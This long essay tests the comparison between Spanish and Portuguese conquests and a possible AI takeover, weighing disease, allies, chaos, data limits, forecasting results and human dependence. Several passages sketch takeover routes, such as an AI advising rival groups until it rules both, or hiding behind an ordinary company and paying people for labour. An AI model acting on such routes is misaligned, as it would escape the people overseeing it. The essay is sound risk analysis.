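In spring 1520, a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to arrest Cortés for acting without permission. Cortés went to the coast and won over most of Narváez's men. While he was away, the Spaniards in Tenochtitlan massacred nobles, and the city rose against them. World History Encyclopedia dates Cortés's return to 24 June. Six nights later, the Spaniards fled along the causeways and lost 400 to 600 men and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. The Mexica inflicted this heavy defeat after watching their opponents for nearly eight months.

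They had little way to foresee what came next. Smallpox reached the city that autumn. Seven ships with men and supplies had appeared off the coast in mid-1520, and three more came in early 1521. By the end of April, Cortés had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, some 700 other foot soldiers and 18 guns. The ships brought horses, weapons and powder, although Kokotajlo describes the Spaniards as cut off from resupply. Townsend considers the ships more important than anything Cortés had with him at the start.

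The Mexica adapted quickly during the siege that followed. They made longer spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. They sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had neither the ammunition nor the expertise to fire it. They understood the problem, but they could not produce steel and gunpowder in time. The city surrendered on 13 August 1521.

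### The story that the Mexica saw gods

Townsend finds no good evidence for the popular story that the Mexica took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, returning from the east. If it were true, the story would be a striking example of a weaker side misunderstanding a stronger one. But Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god. One of the first people to say so in print, in 1552, was his former chaplain, who had never been to the Americas. The parts of the Quetzalcoatl legend first appeared together in the 1560s, in a history that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with students from the Mexica elite.

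These students had a reason to welcome the story, because their families might otherwise have taken the blame for failing to see the danger. The Mexica did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god", but the word could also mean a powerful being or a person who played a god in a ceremony. The Mexica also had no ready term for people from outside the world they knew.

Mexica accounts of the siege don't suggest awe of the Spaniards. When the Spaniards built a catapult, its stone went almost straight up and came down in the wrong place. The Mexica remembered the Spaniards arguing afterwards and jabbing their fingers in one another's faces.

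If we set aside the story about gods, Moctezuma seems to have judged his opponents fairly well but had no good options. Townsend has to infer this from Moctezuma's actions, since no document from his court in those years survives. If the inference is right, the conquest of Mexico supports the premise that a more capable side can get its way (premise 1), but it is weak evidence that people underestimate such opponents.

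### Cajamarca, 1532

The Inca ruler Atahualpa made a clearer mistake. Several years earlier, an epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread overland from Spanish settlements, had killed the previous ruler and his heir. Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in the civil war that followed. He was near the town of Cajamarca with an army of tens of thousands when Pizarro arrived with 168 men.

Atahualpa knew how few the Spaniards were. They said they came in peace and could offer gifts and useful information, so he let them through his mountain defences. His attendants came to the meeting unarmed. Pizarro's men opened fire, killed the attendants and seized Atahualpa. The Inca army held back, probably out of confusion and fear for his life. For months, his subjects obeyed the orders he gave as a prisoner. Pizarro killed him anyway and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca generals.

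Atahualpa apparently thought that 168 men would not dare to attack a ruler whose army surrounded them. Pizarro had better information. He had spoken to Cortés and planned to copy his methods. According to Kokotajlo's notes on Prescott, the Incas knew nothing about the fall of Tenochtitlan eleven years earlier.

Premise 3, that people judge a threat by the opponents they have met and the options they can picture, fits this case well. But Atahualpa could have understood the plan if anyone had explained it to him. Taking a ruler hostage was an old tactic in Europe, and it needed no science that the Incas lacked. A well-informed traveller from Mexico might have saved him by warning him about it. If a superintelligence could invent plans that nobody had ever tried, nobody could warn of them from experience.

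The Incas learned from experience. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had made a puppet ruler, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. Dyck notes that a recent history by Alan Covey describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

### Who took Tenochtitlan

The historian Matthew Restall disputes the idea that a handful of Spaniards defeated an empire. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), he puts the Spanish share of the besiegers at less than 1%. Most of the rest came from peoples who spoke Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, and many had been subjects of the empire. An archaeologist writing for Oxford University Press (2021) notes that tens of thousands of local people took part as warriors, guides and translators.

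The ranges in the table come from Kokotajlo's essay and New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan*, except the initial number of Spaniards, which is Cortés's own count.

| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Spaniards at the start of the campaign | about 900 |
| Indigenous allies | 80,000 to 200,000 |
| Defending warriors | 80,000 to 300,000 |
| Spanish deaths | 450 to 860 |
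| Allied deaths | about 20,000 |
| Defenders' deaths | about 100,000 warriors and 100,000 civilians |

With 900 Spaniards, Restall's figure implies at least 90,000 besiegers, which is within the range. The estimate of 200,000 deaths among the defenders is harder to believe. Tenochtitlan had perhaps 250,000 people before smallpox arrived, so the estimate implies that four fifths of that number died, unless many of the dead came from elsewhere. Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, suggests that around two thirds of the Spaniards and two thirds of the local communities died over the whole war.

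On these estimates, the two armies may have been about the same size. Cortés joined, and helped to widen, a war between Mesoamerican states, rather than beating an empire with 500 men. He could not simply command his allies. At the end of June 1521, after the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them at the top of the main temple, tens of thousands of his allies went home. They came back in July. Townsend links their return to the arrival of another supply ship, while Restall describes defenders weakened by hunger and disease.

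It is therefore fair to ask whether the Spaniards were using their local allies or being used by them. When Tenochtitlan fell, there were about a thousand Spaniards in Mexico, and the states best placed to dominate the region were Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco. Spanish-led campaigns in and around the former empire lasted another 26 years. When a critic raised similar points, Kokotajlo replied that the moment that matters is when the losers missed their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the full consequences took a century. That is a reasonable definition of defeat, but it makes the speed of the conquest much less certain, because nobody knows when the last chance passed.

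Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have lost without allies. But she argues that they could keep those allies only because their weapons, horses and ships made them too dangerous to oppose. She considers the technological gap very large and thinks a later expedition would have won if Cortés had failed. If she is right, Kokotajlo is wrong to call the advantage modest, and Mexico is mostly evidence of what better equipment can do.

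The role of allies is still the most useful part of the comparison with AI. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people who take advice from an AI and people who don't, in which the AI advisers end up ruling both sides. An AI would not need its own army if each group of people thought they were using the AI against the others.

### How much disease explains

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, disputed *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* in the replies to it. He argued that European diseases were the main cause of the American conquests and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He cited estimates that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Incas. In Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century.

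Kokotajlo replied that if disease killed 90% of the population, a force that had seemed able to conquer a region 10,000 times its size had really conquered one 1,000 times its size, which is still astonishing. Barnett responded that a society that has lost nine tenths of its people is weaker than an intact society of the same size, because its chain of command collapses and almost any organised group could then take over.

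Kokotajlo later pointed out that the 90% figure is misleading for the conquest itself. Mexico's population fell by about that much over roughly a century, through several epidemics. *Smallpox and catastrophe*, a set of notes on the subject, rates the epidemics of 1545–46 and 1577–79 as more severe than the first, in 1520.

The death toll of the first smallpox epidemic, in 1520, is uncertain. Brooks, the historian who doubted the early arrest of Moctezuma, also argued that this epidemic was mild. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, checked Brooks's sources against many others and disagreed. McCaa thinks the death rate was well above the usual rate in Europe but below one half, and declines to choose between a fifth, a quarter and a third.

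Even if a third of 150,000 defenders had died, there would still have been more than 100 for every Spaniard. The deaths of rulers probably mattered more. Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, died of smallpox after 80 days in power. His young successor had no time to secure the loyalty of the subject towns, and Cortés won them over one by one. Cortés wrote in 1522 that local people asked him to appoint new chiefs because so many were dying.

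The epidemic also killed Cortés's allies, including Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had persuaded his people to stand by the Spaniards after their defeat. Disease alone therefore doesn't explain why one side won. In Peru it did its greatest damage before Pizarro arrived, by starting the civil war. Disease may have mattered most after the conquests, because the shrinking population became less able to expel the Spaniards.

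Kokotajlo also mentioned the Black Death, which killed a comparable share of Europeans in the fourteenth century without small bands of foreigners taking over their states. This suggests that an epidemic alone is not enough for such a takeover, but no overseas power with better weapons was trying to invade Europe at the time.

### Afonso's ports and the Chinese coast

Disease did not help Afonso, whose opponents had gunpowder and sometimes more cannons than he did. His campaigns are therefore important to Kokotajlo's case, but they were less successful than the essay suggests. It counts the plan as complete by 1513, the year Afonso failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. In 1510 he had captured Goa, lost it within months and had to capture it again.

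He also took ports rather than empires, and he had a large advantage at sea. In the replies to the essay, one reader quoted a historian who called Portuguese warships "functionally unbeatable" by anything else afloat in the region. Another reader explained that one ship could carry as much as about 4,000 horses, so whoever controlled the water could feed or starve a garrison on land.

Kokotajlo argued that he had not picked only the successes, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and there was no other region like the Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to fail to conquer. The coast of China is a partial counterexample. In 1521 a Ming fleet drove Portuguese ships from Tunmen, near present-day Hong Kong, and the next year the Ming defeated another squadron and captured two ships. Ming officials had learned about Portuguese guns from Chinese people who had worked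 with the foreigners, and within a few years government workshops were making copies. The Portuguese finally settled at Macau in the 1550s, with the permission of local officials.

The Portuguese sent only small squadrons and were not trying to conquer China, so these battles don't show what a determined campaign would have achieved. But similar ships and guns achieved much less against a large state that already used gunpowder and had few internal divisions to exploit.

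### Opponents who had time to learn

The Mapuche of southern Chile had no single ruler for the Spaniards to seize. Lautaro, one of their leaders, had been a captive of the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and looked after his horses. In 1553 he led an attack in which fresh groups of warriors wore down the Spaniards and their horses, and Valdivia died. The Mapuche became skilled riders themselves. After an uprising that began in 1598, they destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River, and most of their territory stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied it in the early 1880s.

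Inside knowledge was just as valuable to Paquiquineo, a Native American man who had spent years among the Spaniards and converted to Catholicism. In 1570 a Jesuit mission took him to Virginia as its translator. Once the ships had left, he led a rebellion that killed all but one of the Europeans. According to The New York Review of Books, King Philip II then cancelled further exploration of what is now the eastern seaboard of the United States.

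Kokotajlo gives a similar example from Japan. The Japanese government knew from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming in the 1850s. Before checking, Kokotajlo predicted that Japan's ruler would keep well away from the negotiations, unlike Moctezuma and Atahualpa, and he was right.

Ethiopia used European weapons against a European army. In 1889 its emperor, Menelik II, signed a treaty whose Italian text made the country a protectorate, although the Amharic text did not. Menelik discovered the difference, rejected the treaty and kept acquiring modern rifles and artillery, some of them from Italy. At Adwa in 1896, his army of about 100,000 defeated some 17,000 troops under Italian command.

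| People under attack | What they learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mexica, 1519–1521 | Longer spears and evasive canoes, within months | Defeat |
| Incas, 1532–1572 | Use of captured horses and gunpowder, within years | Defeat after 40 years |
| Ming China, 1521–1522 | How to copy Portuguese guns, within a few years | Trade by permission of Chinese officials |
| Mapuche, from the 1540s | Fighting on horseback, within decades | Independence until the 1880s |
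| Ethiopians, 1880s–1896 | Large-scale use of modern rifles, within two decades | Independence until the Italian conquest of 1935–36 |

All five learned, but only some survived long enough to benefit. The Mexica had about two years from the first meeting to the last battle, and the Spaniards were inside their city for part of that time. The Ming could lose a few ships and carry on. People facing a more capable AI might also learn quickly, but this would help only if they survived their first mistakes and the AI did not improve faster than they did.

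The Zulu victory at Isandlwana in January 1879 is different because the Zulu had not caught up in weapons. About 20,000 warriors, most of them relying on spears, overran a British camp and killed more than 1,300 people. In this case the better-armed side was overconfident. The British commander had split his force and left the camp unfortified. But Britain could replace its losses. It sent reinforcements, fought in tighter formations and defeated the Zulu kingdom within six months.

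These cases are as selectively chosen as Kokotajlo's three, and more Spanish expeditions failed than the famous stories suggest. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, led an army into the northern Inca lands. Many of his men died in the Andean snow, and the survivors found that another Spaniard had got there first. A fair estimate of how often small forces succeeded would require a list of every expedition, including the obscure ones.

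### Different tools, equal minds

The people on both sides of these wars were equally intelligent. Townsend insists on this point and attributes the difference in technology to history and geography. Eurasia had protein-rich crops that made early farming worthwhile, so its people settled down earlier and had more time to develop tools. The Spaniards' advantages were better weapons, more immunity to Old World diseases and information about other conquests.

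This weakens the conquests as evidence about AI. Steel, horses and immunity are resource advantages, and an AI would not begin with ships or cavalry. If it could not obtain something equally useful, the example of Cortés would not apply. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the advantage that experience gave the Spaniards. That is possible, but the conquests can't confirm it, because neither side was more intelligent than the other.

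On the other hand, the conquests show that a gap smaller than the one between people and a superintelligence can do great damage. The Spaniards' opponents could understand most of their advantages and often copy them. Pizarro didn't need a plan that Atahualpa couldn't understand. If an AI could invent better tools and gather information faster than people could respond, it might create advantages of this kind for itself. We can't learn from sixteenth-century history whether it could do so while people were watching and before they had copied its methods.

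### Explorers who starved among well-fed neighbours

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses lost European explorers to show how little intelligence can do without local knowledge. One was Narváez, who had failed to arrest Cortés. In 1528 he marched inland in Florida with about 300 men and lost contact with his ships. Only four of the men reached Mexico City, eight years later. Narváez's men had much the same weapons and background as Cortés's, but they had no rich city to occupy, no allies like the Tlaxcalans, and no interpreter as good as Malinche, the Indigenous woman who translated for Cortés.

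The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, in country where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha had given them cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers learned to grind nardoo into flour, but they apparently missed steps that make it safe to eat. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, so they grew weaker while eating large amounts of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

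Henrich's third example is the expedition of John Franklin, whose 129 men all died in the late 1840s in a part of the Canadian Arctic where Inuit had raised families for centuries. This comparison is less fair, because the land could feed small groups of skilled hunters but perhaps not a hundred sailors at once. Henrich concludes that people survive mainly through knowledge their communities built up over generations, which even a clever newcomer can't work out in time.

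Cortés avoided this fate by getting local knowledge from people, including his interpreters and allies. An AI trained on much of what people have written would start with far more of this knowledge than he did. But much practical knowledge has never been written down. The Yandruwandha, for example, passed on their way of preparing nardoo by showing one another how to do it.

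## What greater intelligence cannot achieve: chance, missing data and dependence on others

Burke and Wills died because they lacked knowledge that they couldn't work out in time. Some critics of the argument from intelligence gaps think similar obstacles would hold back even a superintelligence. Some events are unpredictable, however intelligent the observer, and reasoning can't supply facts that nobody has collected. A machine in a data centre also depends on people for electricity and repairs.

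These limits are real, but they do not always protect the agent's opponents. A limit that opponents also face helps them only if it reduces the agent's advantage.

### How small errors ruin a forecast

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially:

error after time t = starting error × e^(λt)

Here λ is the rate at which the error grows. A forecast fails when the error reaches a size that matters. Measuring the starting state a million times more accurately delays that failure by ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ, because the error must first grow by an extra factor of a million. Another millionfold improvement adds only the same delay.

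AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* (Jeffrey Heninger, 2023) analyses a game in which the player tries to keep a ball bouncing between three round discs on a frictionless table. Each disc has a radius of 2 cm, and the discs stand 5 cm apart. Two balls that approach a disc on parallel paths, very close together, hit its curved edge at slightly different angles, so they leave in slightly different directions and move further apart on the way to the next disc. With these dimensions, the distance between them grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

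If the error grows fivefold with each bounce, λ is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce, so a millionfold better measurement extends the forecast by about 8.6 bounces. The table shows how long a forecast lasts before the error reaches the radius of a disc.

| Starting error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 11.9 |

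Nobody can do much better than the last row. According to quantum mechanics, measuring the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain, which would spoil the forecast just as quickly. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that physical limits of this kind apply to any mind, however much computing power it has. According to the AI Impacts wiki, almost everyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, chess can be played much better than the best humans play it, and nobody can play the chaotic part of pinball well. A much more capable agent would have a large advantage only in activities that resemble chess.

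### Acting without a long forecast

Some people are nevertheless far better at pinball than others. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They keep it away from the parts of the table where they can't predict its path. One reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* commented that control usually works this way, because it is foolish to get into situations that require genius to handle.

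An agent can also correct its course as it goes. Suppose a player could measure the position of Heninger's ball to within 0.1 mm after every bounce and then nudge it. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce, and the next measurement would reduce it to 0.1 mm again. The player could keep the ball in play indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead. But this works only if the player can see the ball and reach it faster than the errors grow. On a real table, the player can't touch the ball between the discs.

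In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that no AI could draw up a single plan for world conquest that covered every contingency. But an expert at a board game doesn't work out the whole game before the first move either, and still beats a novice by responding better to each new position. Sotala therefore expects a superhuman AI's advantage to come from adapting faster than its opponents.

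The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if unpredictable systems made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either, yet they have found plenty of regularities to exploit. To show that chaos would stop a superintelligence, critics would need to show that people have already found nearly all of these regularities. The essay adds that some chaotic systems can be controlled. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, normally swings unpredictably, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

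This is a good answer to anyone who thinks chaos rules out superintelligence altogether. It doesn't show that the systems an AI would need to control, such as governments and armies, are predictable enough. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested asking a very capable AI for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. We don't know how many such plans exist for defeating people who resist.

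Chance helps the weaker side somewhat. If a coin toss decided one contest in five and the stronger side won all the others, the weaker side would win one in ten. That is much better than an amateur's chance against a chess engine, but it is poor protection if people must win every contest.

### When thinking has to wait for facts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in October 2024 that people should ask how much each extra unit of intelligence adds, as economists do for labour or land. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes the example of an air force, which gains little from hiring pilots if it has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary of Amodei's essay, lists five things that can run short in this way:

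- Experiments take time, however quickly someone interprets them.
- Some problems need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex to predict or control well.
- People may resist a change, or the law may require their involvement.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Suppose that developing a drug takes four years of thinking and six years of trials. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster would cut the total from ten years to just over six, but no further increase in thinking speed could bring it below six.

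Better thinking can reduce the number of trials, though. If each trial takes two years and one drug in five succeeds, developers who test one drug at a time will need ten years on average. If they understood the disease well enough to pick drugs that succeed half the time, they would need only four. Amodei expected greater intelligence to open up more ways around the other limits over time, but never to remove them completely.

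How far thinking can replace trials depends on the subject. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whom Sotala cites, argued that an AI would have to learn slowly because knowledge comes from interacting with the world. Sotala replies that learners need feedback but can often get it from records. Serious chess students cover up a grandmaster's next move, guess it and then look. An AI could test its predictions about people in the same way, using the many conversations recorded online. Sotala thought that mathematics and software security would need little contact with the world, while physics would probably need new experiments. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 fits this forecast for mathematics.

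Even sparse records can contain more information than people notice. Researchers have used the pages people "like" on Facebook to build personality profiles slightly more accurate than those given by the people's friends. But no records show how people would respond to a superintelligence that was trying to defeat them. To find out, an AI would have to experiment on its opponents, which might alert them.

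Sotala also cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants develop expertise, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers perform poorly even with long experience. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon finds out whether yesterday's forecast was right, but an intelligence analyst may never find out whether an assessment was correct. An AI could do better in such a profession if it learned more from the little feedback available, but intelligence can't make up for a complete lack of feedback.

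### Diminishing returns and small advantages

According to Noahpinion, François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argues more generally that intelligence has a maximum. He thinks of intelligence as how efficiently an agent converts information into skill, and efficiency has a limit. Making an agent smarter is then like polishing a ball to make it rounder, which hardly changes the ball once it is nearly a perfect sphere. Chollet accepts that individual people have not reached the maximum.

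Higher ability keeps making a difference, at least within the human range. Sotala cites a 50-year American study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people who took ability tests when they were young. It compared the top and bottom quarters of a group already in the most able 1% of the population. About 32% of the top quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter, and 3% won permanent posts at leading American universities, compared with 0.4%.

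Universities have few permanent posts, so a candidate who is slightly better than the others can win one, and these figures don't show that the top quarter did seven times better research. But a conflict is also a competition, so an agent can beat its opponents with a small absolute advantage, as long as that advantage affects who wins. Chollet's limit would protect people only where they were so close to the maximum that the remaining difference wouldn't affect who won, as in noughts and crosses.

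### Whether long-range strategy rewards intelligence

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps least with plans that run for years and depend on the choices of thousands of people, as a plan to take over a company or a country might. They compare long-range strategy with weather forecasting, where complex models clearly beat simple ones a few days ahead, but beyond some point even the best do no better than a rule of thumb.

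They therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. Engineers can test a bridge design before building the bridge, but a company can fully test a ten-year strategy only by following it for ten years. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with a company run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have a decisive advantage. On this view, people who use AIs for short tasks could compete with an AI that has long-term goals.

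The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, quoted in an early draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, gave an example of how much long-range history depends on chance. If Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been conceived as girls, the twentieth century would have taken another course, and no expert could work out which one.

Barak and Edelman also use test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. The average man scored about 5, while mayors averaged 6.2, members of parliament 6.4 and the heads of large companies 6.7. Doctors scored higher, at 7.4. Barak and Edelman reason that if information processing were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of the population.

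This is weak evidence, because the scores show who gets a job rather than who does it well. Medical schools select for academic ability, whereas voters and company boards also look for charm, experience and connections. Among chief executives, average scores rose with company size, from 5.8 in the smallest group to 6.7 in the largest. Barak and Edelman answer that companies pay their leaders so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if that were profitable.

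Their argument about training is stronger. Many AIs learn by trial and error from a reward at the end of a task. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 1 in 170 attempts will get through 100 steps, but only about 1 in 28,500 will get through 200. Long tasks therefore give the AI very few successes to learn from. Nobody can go back to an earlier point in a political campaign and try something else, as a chess program can in a game.

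One reader of the essay pointed out that the critics have to rule out every strategy that people couldn't match, because an AI would need only one. Another disputed the division of jobs, arguing that scientists can follow research programmes for decades, while many company heads worry mainly about the next quarter.

Barak and Edelman's own footnote on chess also raises a difficulty. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and engines consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. If strategy went the same way, a human chief executive with AI advisers would either approve their advice or make it worse.

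The disagreement is about whether a series of short-term successes can add up to a long-term one. An agent that gathers money, computers and allies is better prepared for almost any future, so it doesn't need to know which one will happen. The unpredictability of the distant future offers little protection if these resources are enough to win, but considerable protection if winning requires a particular chain of events over several years. That unpredictability also hinders everyone else's plans.

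### Two predictions to check against 2026

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the word "intelligence". In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who have its help.

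Narayanan and Kapoor also think that chess gives a misleading impression of how far machines can surpass people. Engines win largely because they calculate faster, and few real tasks depend on speed of calculation. In many other tasks, people are already close to what the two call the "irreducible error", the mistakes that remain because events are partly random. They therefore predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

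The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that test something close to the first prediction. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Score of the AI team |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
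| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the last two seasons is too small to distinguish from chance. They still held the top four places when people and programs competed individually, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Several AI systems now match them so closely on the institute's test that the remaining differences could be chance. On questions drawn from prediction markets, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

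The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do today. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with an old measurement of people. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where professionals compete every season. Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

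By these results, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction still holds in December 2026, because the programs have matched people but not done meaningfully better. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, describes both predictions as already false or soon to be false. The forecasting prediction may soon prove false, but the current scores can't settle whether it will. They would look the same whether the programs had reached a ceiling that people had already reached or were passing the human level as they improved.

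Another result fits the idea of a ceiling. Entrants in the ForecastBench test see the current market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the forecasters tested clearly beat that price, and that 442 did worse than if they had copied it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Perhaps nobody can do much better than the market on these questions, or perhaps it is possible but nobody has done it yet. Older evidence suggests that most people are well below any ceiling. In a forecasting contest that Sotala describes, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead.

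The persuasion prediction is harder to check. AI out-persuaded skilled humans in the 2026 experiments, but few of the listeners had much to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly, and the later donation experiment had only £1 at stake. Their prediction about self-interest therefore remains untested. However, the AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from its speed, so Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that speed would rarely matter looks wrong for persuasion.

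### Refusing to work for a machine

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they hope that methods engineers already apply to other technology can stop capable systems from acquiring power. For example, engineers can limit a system's access to what its task requires and add a circuit breaker that stops it automatically when it crosses a safety limit.

An AI's physical needs seem to give people another way to stop it. It runs on electricity and on chips that eventually fail, and it relies on others for physical work. If everyone who supplied the power, chips and labour refused to continue, it would stop.

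An AI's dependence on people offers more protection when it needs many helpers. A single person can post a parcel or open a bank account. Suppose an AI asked 1,000 people to do something of this kind, and each independently had a 99% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them would refuse is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Running a power grid or a chip factory, by contrast, takes thousands of skilled people cooperating for years. Dependence on people is therefore a weak defence against a single harmful act but a much better one against an AI trying to keep running without human consent.

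Even for large projects, the AI wouldn't need to persuade people to share its goals. It could pay them, or hide behind an ordinary company whose employees never learned who was giving the instructions. Most power station workers don't ask what each customer does with the electricity. Cortés's allies in Mexico also fought for their own reasons.

Refusing also hurts the people who refuse. A supplier who turns down a contract may lose it to a competitor, so each would prefer that somebody else refused. The harm grows as hospitals, banks and businesses come to rely on the AI, because switching it off then interrupts their work too. People could reduce this harm by preparing other systems in advance to take over.

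AI's dependence on people may also shrink. AI is still unreliable at controlling robots, and no robots run the whole chain from mines to finished chips. Better robots would weaken the protection this dependence gives people, one job at a time, and businesses would have ordinary commercial reasons to buy them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They think market forces will favour this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, although they admit that companies will always be tempted to automate whole tasks. Their reasoning works well for an unreliable AI, but less well for one that does its job excellently while pursuing a goal its owners haven't noticed, since they would see no financial reason to keep supervising it.

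### Gorillas, a cat and the emus

People on both sides of the debate compare humans with animals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the "gorilla problem" in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas share ancestors with people, and their survival now depends on what people decide. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their own future alongside much more intelligent machines.

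The comparison with gorillas shows that a species can lose control of its future without losing a war. People took the gorillas' land mostly because they wanted farms and timber, not because they wished gorillas harm. But people's advantage didn't come only from individual intelligence, since an unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla. Barak and Edelman think people's ability to pass on knowledge probably matters more than the difference in intelligence between one human and one chimpanzee. An AI could also use that shared knowledge, but so could the people opposing it.

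In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Ceglowski, a critic of the case for AI danger, asked how the physicist Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking was almost completely paralysed, so Ceglowski argued that his intelligence would not help, and that an AI without a body would be in a similar position. In a second version, Albert Einstein has a healthy body but has to use force rather than his knowledge of physics.

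Intelligence is little help in getting a cat into a carrier in a few minutes without hands. Given more time, owners usually succeed by leaving the carrier open for a week with food inside or asking a vet for a sedative. Stephen Hawking, who couldn't use his hands, could have asked an assistant. Owners also want the cat unhurt, which rules out many methods that are open to an opponent who doesn't care about its welfare.

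Barak and Edelman give the example of persuading a dog to give up a bone. Even an intelligent owner can't reason with the dog, because it doesn't understand arguments, but the owner can offer it steak. People understand both arguments and bribes, so a machine would have more ways to influence people than people have to influence dogs.

Ceglowski's other example is Australia's failed war on emus. In late 1932, the army sent three men with two machine guns and about 10,000 rounds of ammunition to protect wheat farms in Western Australia from about 20,000 emus. The emus scattered into small groups and were hard to hit. After about a month, the officer in charge claimed 986 kills, roughly 5% of the birds, and the army withdrew.

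The emu story shows more about effort than about intelligence. Australia could have sent far more soldiers if the emus had threatened its survival. Instead, it chose the cheaper method of paying hunters a bounty for each bird. Hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. Farmers also put up fences, which don't require anyone to predict where an emu will run.

| Animal | What people wanted | How hard they tried | Result |
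|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | Land and timber | Hard, but not against gorillas as such | Gorillas lost much of their habitat |
| Cat | An unhurt cat in a carrier | For a few minutes | The cat may win that day |
| Emus, 1932 | Fewer birds on wheat farms, at low cost | Three soldiers for about a month | Most of the birds escaped |

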